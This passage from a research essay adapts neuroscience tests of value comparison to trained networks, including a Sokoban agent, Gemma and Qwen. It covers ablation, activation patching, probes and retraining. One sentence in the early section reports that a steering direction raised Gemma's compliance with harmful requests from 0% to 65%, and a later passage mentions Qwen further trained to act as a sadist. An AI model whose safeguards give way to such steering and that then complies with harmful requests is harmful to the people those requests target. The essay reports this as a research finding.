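Signals closer to a network's output control it more easily, whatever they represent, so a large effect from editing a signal is weak evidence that the signal represents value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that editing the channels that pass on the next move in the Sokoban agent changed its action in 99.7% of attempts, compared with 86.3% for the channels that hold the paths of the boxes.

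Gilg and colleagues' direction also has wide effects. Adding it to every token raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%. They also chose their largest steering strength after seeing the results, so they did not predict the near-total control they report.

Experimenters can avoid choosing how strongly to change a network's activity by copying activity from another run. They run the network on a menu with two drops of A, copy the activity for that option, and paste it into a run that offers one drop of A against four of B. An agent that compares values should now choose A, because two drops of A are worth 6 and four drops of B are worth 4. The pasted activity is also of a kind the network normally produces. The method works only if the activity for one option can be separated from the rest, which is easier when each option has its own words in a prompt than when the same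 population of units carries a mix of signals.

### Flattening the curve without moving it

Damaging the part of a network that compares values should make its choices less consistent without changing the relative value of the options. The network should still respond normally when there is only one option. Together, these three results rule out damage to the stored values, which would shift the choice curve, and damage to the network's ability to respond at all.

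The pattern of errors also helps distinguish a comparison from a list, because a damaged comparison errs mostly on close offers, while a damaged list can err on any menu. Suppose the damage adds a random error, with a standard deviation of 1, to the gap between the two leading candidates. The scoring agent is then right 84% of the time on the first three menus, where the values differ by 1, and 98% of the time on the last, where they differ by 2. The menu agent's top candidate always leads by one vote, so that agent is right 84% of the time on every menu.

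As in the stimulation experiments, noisier values could produce the same flattening. Damage to a real brain may not produce flattening alone, since it also moved the midpoint in the mice that Kuwabara and colleagues studied.

The effect of damaging a part can also be larger or smaller than the part's normal contribution. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, which stop singing properly when researchers briefly silence one brain region but recover after permanent damage to it. Silencing it suddenly also disrupts the areas that normally receive its signals. In language models, later components can partly make up for a deleted attention head, to a degree that varies with the input.

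A null result is therefore hard to interpret, as it was in Gardner and colleagues' rats. One remedy is to damage several candidates together. In mice preparing a movement, researchers silenced a motor area in one half of the brain, and its activity recovered quickly once they stopped. When they silenced the area in both halves, activity did not recover in time for the movement. Silencing only one half would not have revealed that either half could restore the other.

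The result also depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing signal. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied pairs of equally large subnetworks, one of which reproduced a language model's answers better than the other. The usual way to score a subnetwork is to replace all signals from outside it and measure how close the output stays to the original. On a task about comparing years, the worse subnetwork scored better in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements came from another prompt, and in 53.4% when they were zeros.

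The measure of which subnetwork was better also used activations from other prompts as replacements, which favours that method. Still, setting units to zero can give the remaining units inputs that never occur in normal use, and this kind of ablation has been used on both the recurrent networks and the Sokoban agent. A result is more trustworthy if it holds whether the replacements are zeros, averages or activations from other inputs.

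### Cutting the competition

In the last test, the experimenter removes only the connections through which the candidates suppress one another, then counts how many candidates stay active. When the scoring agent is offered 1A against 2B without these connections, its two units stay active at 3 and 2. The menu agent has one vote for A and none for B, with or without the connections. A network passes if more than one candidate stays active, which rules out a network that only forms one.

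This test does not show that the candidates are values. Two Sokoban paths stayed active after the cut, even though their strength did not follow reward. In a language model, where options may compete for attention instead, the equivalent of the cut is to hold the attention weights fixed.

### Why two options are not enough

The two agents differ partly because the menu agent treats each menu as a separate case. Many networks instead respond smoothly to the amounts on offer, and with two options the distinction can then vanish. Suppose a network gives each option a score that depends on the whole menu,

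score of A = a·q_A + b·q_B

score of B = c·q_A + d·q_B

and the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the scores. Subtracting c·q_A + b·q_B from both scores then changes no choice, and leaves

score of A = (a − c)·q_A

score of B = (d − b)·q_B

Each option's score now depends only on its own quantity. For example, if a, b, c and d are 2, −0.5, −1 and 0.5, the new scores are 3q_A and q_B, which are the values in the scoring agent. Any linear rule that maps menus of two options to choices is therefore also a rule that scores each option separately. Testing new quantities of A and B would not distinguish the two descriptions, because both predict the same choice for every pair of quantities.

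Choices among three or more options can distinguish a general linear rule from one that scores each option separately. With n options, a general linear rule has n² weights, but only the gaps between scores affect the choices, which leaves n(n − 1) numbers that matter. A rule that scores each option separately has only n. With two options both counts are 2, but with three they are 6 and 3.

| Options | Numbers in a general linear rule | Numbers in a scoring rule |
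|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 |

The extra numbers let the amount of C on offer change the odds of choosing A over B, which can't happen under a linear scoring rule. An experimenter can test for this by adding C to the menu and checking whether those odds change. A change wouldn't rule out some other form of value comparison, because competition between the options can also let a third option affect the odds between the other two.

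Another test is to give the network a new pairing. Suppose a network learns to choose between A and B and between B and C, and is then offered A against C for the first time. If it scores each juice separately, it should be indifferent between one drop of A and 1.5 drops of C. A network without separate scores could have its point of indifference anywhere, because the choices it learned determine only four of the six numbers in the general rule. Battista and colleagues ran a related test when they switched from three-way to two-way choices.

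### What has no counterpart in a network

*Cell types* mean little in most artificial networks. Neurons differ in their chemistry and in whether they excite or inhibit others, whereas the units in a layer usually follow the same formula. A clustering algorithm may still sort them into groups, as it did with the transistors. Battista and colleagues' networks are an exception because the researchers built in separate excitatory and inhibitory units.

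*Anatomical location* means even less in a trained network. It matters in the brain because nearby neurons often share inputs and an electrode excites whatever lies around its tip. The order of units within a network's layer is arbitrary, so shuffling them along with their connections gives the same network. The layer, the token and, in the Sokoban agent, the board square do matter. But the dispute over whether the medial or the lateral orbitofrontal cortex is needed for choice has no equivalent among the units of one layer.

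*Response times* are uninformative when a network always takes the same number of steps, but the number of passes the Sokoban agent makes before settling on one path may serve instead.

*Single-unit selectivity* is a poor guide when a network spreads each quantity over many units and each unit helps represent many quantities. Hu and colleagues point to evidence that a unit's selectivity often fails to predict how much the network depends on that unit. The same problem arises in brains. In the monkey prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read task variables from the population after leaving out the individually selective neurons. For a similar reason, Kimmel and colleagues had to look for directions in the population activity of the orbitofrontal cortex. Directions are usually the better place to start in a large network, but single channels were readable in the Sokoban agent, so both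 are worth checking.

*Noise correlations* are shared fluctuations in the firing of two neurons when an animal sees the same offers repeatedly. Neuroscientists use them as clues to shared inputs, and also test whether a neuron's random variation predicts which offer the animal takes. Most trained networks have no such variation. A language model that picks its words at random does so only after it has computed their scores. Battista and colleagues added noise to every unit, so the analysis would be possible in their networks. But it is a substitute for intervening, which researchers can do directly in a network.

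Without noise, a network that always takes the option with the higher score has a choice curve that is a vertical step, with no steepness to measure. The experimenter can use the scores just before the choice or add a fixed amount of noise to the units.

### What only a network allows

In a trained network, unlike a brain, an experimenter can record every unit, return to exactly the same state as often as needed, and change one connection while leaving everything else alone. Complete recording seems the least valuable of these advantages. Jonas and Kording had it for a simulated microprocessor, and standard neuroscience analyses still did little to explain how the chip processes information.

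Reading a network's weights may be more useful than ablation, because the weights are the same for every input, while an ablation shows only what happens on the inputs the researchers tried. In the Sokoban agent, the first two layers that process the image contain no thresholds, so the researchers could multiply them together with the next set of weights. This gave a single 9 by 9 pattern for each channel, which shows which surroundings of a square start a path there. Weights become harder to read when thresholds and many layers lie between a connection and the output.

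Researchers can also retrain the same network, either from different random weights to see whether a mechanism recurs, or after changing what one good is worth to see which connections change as a result, as Battista and colleagues did with 50 networks. Retraining is a much stronger manipulation than any available with a monkey.

Retraining can also move the signal. Gilg and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen's ordinary preferences and applied it to a version further trained to behave as a sadist. The probe's predictions correlated at −0.10 with that version's preferences, while a probe trained on the new version reached 0.71. Someone relying on the old probe would have concluded that the retrained model had no value signal. After a network is retrained, the probe has to be trained again and any tests passed earlier have to be repeated.

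The most useful advantage of trained networks may be that researchers can build ones whose mechanism they know. They could train some networks that must score each option separately and others that can only store menus, hide which is which, and ask a colleague to sort them with the six tests. That would show how often each test gives the wrong answer, which neuroscientists can't easily find out from animals. It would also answer Jonas and Kording's call to test methods on known systems first. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein did something similar for the analysis of action-value neurons by simulating a learner that had no action values, but nobody has yet done it for all six tests.

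### How the three networks score

The table shows how the tests apply to Battista and colleagues' recurrent networks, the Sokoban agent and Gemma. "Partly" means that researchers ran a weaker version of the test or that only part of the prediction held.

| Test | Recurrent networks | Sokoban agent | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded signal for every option | Passed | Partly: both paths are active, but their strength does not follow reward | Partly: probes read the value of tasks shown alone |
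| Menu invariance and common scale | Partly: input connections follow the goods' values; invariance untested | Untested: every target pays the same | Partly: one direction covers many kinds of task; invariance of the second option untested |
| Offer signals before outcome signals | Passed | Partly: two paths appear before one wins, in one level | Passed, by intervention |
| Predicted shift of the indifference point | Untested | Untested | Partly: choices move the right way; the amount is untested |
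| Flatter curve, values and single-option behaviour intact | Partly: value information survives and choice fails; no curve measured | Untested | Untested |
| Several candidates active after cutting the competition | Partly: both values survive, but the cut removed all recurrent connections | Passed, in one level | Untested |

Some of these entries are generous. The recurrent networks pass the test of order based on which variable best fits each unit over time, but the scoring agent shows that a choice can be readable before the network has made it. The ablation result supports the pass, because removing the recurrent connections eliminated the choice signals but left the value signals. The Gemma column describes a single model. Qwen, which barely responded to steering, would score lower on the shift and on the order of the signals.

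Some of the missing tests would be easier to run than others. With a few lines of code, someone could strengthen the recurrent networks' input connections for one good by a third and check whether that good's relative value rises by a third. The Sokoban agent would first need retraining on targets with different payoffs. In Gemma, researchers would have to find the value comparison before they could test the effect of damaging it.
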